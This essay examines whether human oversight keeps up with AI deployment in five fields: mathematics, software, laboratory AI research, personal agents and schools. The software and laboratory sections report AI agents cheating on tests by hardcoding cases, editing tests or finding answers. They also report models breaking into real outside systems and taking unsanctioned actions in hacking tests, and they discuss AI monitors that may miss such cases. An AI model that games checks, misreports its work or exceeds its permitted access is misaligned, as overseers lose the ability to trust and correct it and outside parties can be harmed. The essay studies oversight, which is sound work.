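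In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) extend their case to work with little regulation. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the doing, but they argue that greater ability alone won't automate the other two parts. Delivery includes much of the checking and the responsibility, so if they are right, people will still be in a position to oversee AI. The coding study partly supports them, since releases grew far less than code did.

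The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical work, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's impact. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. In Catalini and colleagues' model, such a break would lower the cost to automate for all tasks but leave the cost of human checking unchanged.

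The two accounts differ most over what a company does when it can't afford to check an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow adoption, while Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into deploying the AI anyway. Judging by the table of costs, either can happen, depending on who pays for the mistakes. A regulator, a court or a demanding customer can make a company wait. But a clinic loses little when an AI scribe leaves out a symptom, and hospitals have adopted scribes quickly.

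The conclusion should therefore be narrower. Deployment is likely to outpace oversight where AI performs well on cheap tests, the buyer benefits quickly, the real outcome is slow to appear, expensive to measure or disputed, and whoever decides to use the AI doesn't bear the consequences of undetected errors.

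## Which domains the argument points to

One can test that conclusion outside medicine by asking the same questions about each field: what feedback trains the AI, how soon anyone can know whether a result was right, who pays, who decides to use the AI, and who can detect and stop its mistakes.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has the best checks of the fields considered here. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would take more than two years. The Lean and Mathlib communities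 certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still have to confirm that the computer proved the right thing. To state in Lean that there are infinitely many primes, a mathematician could write that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. If the mathematician forgot the words "larger than n", Lean would accept a one-line proof that uses the prime 2 for every n, which would show only that a prime exists. But a theorem's statement and definitions are usually far shorter than its proof, so a few experts can check them in reasonable time.

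Some AI mathematics lacks this kind of check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of them include proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026), which leaves about 400 for mathematicians to read. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after posting them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026), a kind of mistake Lean would normally catch.

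The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate would be far too low for software that reads X-rays, but it is acceptable in mathematics, at least where researchers can use a computer to reject the failures with almost no effort.

Hardly anyone pays for a proof. Anthropic and OpenAI covered the cost themselves, probably in part because proving a famous theorem advertises a model. AI therefore advanced far in mathematics without customers who earned or saved money by using it, so the premise about payment explains little here.

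### Software engineering

Software can be checked quickly and has paying customers. A quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

The use of AI agents is even more concentrated. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

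Counting actions exaggerates coding's lead. Suppose a coding agent makes 50 calls to fix a bug and a customer service agent makes 10 to answer a complaint. If each kind of work produced half of the calls, the agents would be answering five complaints for every bug they fixed. Anthropic acknowledges this bias. It also could study only its own customers, over a few months ending in early 2026. Still, Anthropic reports elsewhere that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

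A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of its privacy rules.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That's plausible, but users interrupt only when they notice something, so the interruption rate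 doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

### Why passing the tests isn't enough

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to repair the code that calculates refunds, and three tests check the result. A $20 item and a $50 item returned within 30 days should each be refunded in full, and a $20 item returned later should get no refund. The agent could pass all three tests by writing the general rule, by writing code that recognizes those three cases and gives the expected answers, or by changing the tests. Even an agent that writes the rule in good faith may refund too much on an item bought with a half-price voucher if no test covers vouchers.

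Some agents pass tests by finding the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term solution contamination for cases where an agent solves a test task with information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. For instance, an agent repairing an old bug in a public program might look up the fix a programmer has since published.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security start-up Gray Swan published results for agents in 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

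| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

At those rates, the best model would cheat in eight of 1,000 runs and the worst in 628. Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a buyer can't rely on the developer's name. The scenarios come from safety tests, and the rates in ordinary work may well be lower.

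Other testers have found the same behavior. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses an AI monitor to read the complete record of each run and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. All five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated. When researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The easiest check, asking the agent whether it followed the rules, is therefore unreliable.

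Human review is still the bottleneck between writing code and shipping it. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 700 firms. Review times at those firms rose by 49% and requests for review nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on the finding. This is bad for productivity but fairly good news for oversight, because a firm that had given up on checking would have shipped more.

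Software companies have a reason to keep checking, since a broken checkout page costs the shop sales that same day. But a security hole may stay hidden for years, and when somebody exploits it, much of the harm falls on customers whose data is stolen.

### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Much of this work has an excellent training signal, since companies can measure whether a change makes the training program faster, and a benchmark can score a new model quickly. Competition pushes each company hard to move fast. The people who build a model are also its first users, so they can use it to build its successor without a purchasing committee or a sales contract.

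Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Humans supervised the work, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, so an error the models share would affect both the work and its measurement.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since studied the effect on the pace of progress, sending the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for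 about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without it Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace.

The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers can't settle the matter themselves.

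Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it contained measurements, while the November remark came from an interview. Things may also have changed between the two.

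Speed is much easier to measure than whether a more capable model is safe to use inside the company, and the evidence on safety is thin. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

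METR raised similar doubts about the risks of automated research in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" level in its own safety policy, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

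It is hard to say who is right, because models now score so near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests no longer separate them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Wording also matters when a company reports on itself. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but the private version added that more than doubling it seemed plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

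### Finding an incident in 481 million records

Incidents at Anthropic show how long detection can take. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff came across that set while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

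Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude read those. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but four incidents are a very small test of sensitivity, and a Claude model reading the records of other Claude models may overlook the same things they did.

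An outside tester, UK AISI, found another case when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These were tests of hacking ability, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary research work, but the case shows why a laboratory needs to know what its agents can access.

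Both Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's changes after a research model gained limited internet access in September. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But someone has to notice a problem before giving that order, and a faster shutdown would not have shortened the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident.

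Anthropic has also promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this commitment to bank supervision. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers that bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. It also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The objection is right about authority, but it undervalues METR's role in detecting problems. METR did publish conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and the fourth incident came to light because staff were preparing records for METR.

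The companies still write most of their own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that an Anthropic compliance framework has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes that outsiders get almost all their evidence on automated AI research from what companies choose to release.

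AI research best fits the argument's conclusion. Its results can be scored quickly, the company benefits immediately, and the company alone decides whether to use the model. An undetected flaw could harm people far outside the company. But the companies also have something to lose, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in September, so the incentives are mixed.

### Personal agents

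A personal agent acts for one person through that person's own accounts. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Some may have tried it once and stopped.

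Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a cheap hotel near the hospital where her father is having surgery, and to tell her landlord that the rent will be late. Software can check within seconds whether the booking went through and the email was sent. It can't check whether a better hotel was available for $40 less, and she could find out only by doing the search she wanted to avoid. If the email was tactless, she may learn of it when the landlord declines to renew her lease, or she may never connect the two.

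Even small rates produce large numbers here. If 10 million people each had an agent take five actions a day, and 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, agents would take 400,000 irreversible actions a day. The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's data, half of which is software engineering. Agents that shop and write to people would probably have a higher rate.

The user of an AI agent bears most of the harm from its mistakes, unlike a clinic whose AI scribe leaves out a symptom. That should make users careful, and some are, but a person who overpays by $40 without knowing it has no reason to become more careful. A card issuer can reverse a charge that the customer disputes, but nobody can unsend an email the agent has sent. The company that runs the agent can spot a pattern of errors more easily than any single user, but it earns its subscription fee whether or not it looks for one.

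### Schools

Students were quick to use AI too, and they also get an immediate reward. A chatbot can write an essay on Thursday night that earns a good grade on Friday. An exam months later, or a first job, shows whether the student has learned to write. If a developer trained a model to produce work that teachers grade highly, the model could get better at homework without helping students learn to write.

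Research on AI and learning lags behind AI's use in education. A Stanford review, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), found 1,686 papers on the subject, of which only 52 (3%) could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

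Unlike the other fields, schools have an authority that can refuse AI. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The districts acted while the evidence was still thin, and their rules may also block the AI explanations and practice that seem to help. A district can control AI use on classroom computers but has little control over phones at home.

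Outcomes in education are slow to appear, but they can be measured. A district could give an AI tutor to half of its classes, chosen at random, and test every student without AI three months later. But the trial would cost money and take a school year, by which time the tutor may have changed.

### Where the pattern fails

Mathematics departs from the pattern because AI advanced there without a paying customer. Finance is the opposite case. Banks and investment firms have digital records, money and, for some tasks, results they can measure by the end of the day, yet finance made up only a few percent of the agent activity that Anthropic recorded. Regulation and Anthropic's mix of customers may each explain part of this. Anthropic also notes that software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale. They may have started with their own work because they understood it, in which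 case coding leads partly because of who built the agents, as well as because of tests and wages.

The software firms with longer review queues also don't fit the most worrying version of the argument. They couldn't easily check everything, and many apparently waited. The school districts show that an authority can act before anyone has measured the harm.

A bigger weakness is that all five fields were chosen because AI is already prominent in them. A fair test would start with a list of occupations, score each on the same questions without looking at how much AI it uses, and then compare the scores with later AI use and failures. Until then, the table below is best read as a set of predictions. For each field, the last row gives an observation that would count against the reading above it.

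| | Mathematics | Software engineering | AI research in laboratories | Personal agents | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Proof checker; nearly perfect | Tests; fast but incomplete | Benchmarks and training speed; strong for ability, weak for safety | Completed task; weak on quality | Grades and correct answers; weak on learning |
| Feedback delay | Minutes to days for Lean proofs | Seconds for tests, up to years for security flaws | Hours for scores, months or longer for misconduct | Seconds to never | Months to years |
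| Who pays | Mostly the developers | Employers, who save on wages | The laboratories | Subscribers | Families, schools, or nobody where the tool is free |
| Who controls adoption | Individual mathematicians and developers | Employers and engineers | The laboratory itself | The user | Districts in class, students at home |
| Who can detect and stop errors | Anyone with the proof file | Reviewers, if they have time | Mostly the laboratory, with invited evaluators | The user, for visible errors; the provider | Teachers, in part |
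| Reading | Oversight keeps up | Oversight keeps up on ordinary bugs and lags on security | Oversight lags | Oversight probably lags | Oversight lags outside the classroom |
| What would count against it | Many certified proofs turn out to state the wrong theorem | Security flaws per release fall as AI writes more of the code | Evaluators with full access and the power to publish keep finding nothing that the company had missed | Audits of random purchases and emails find few errors that users had overlooked | Long randomized trials show lasting gains from the tools that students already choose |
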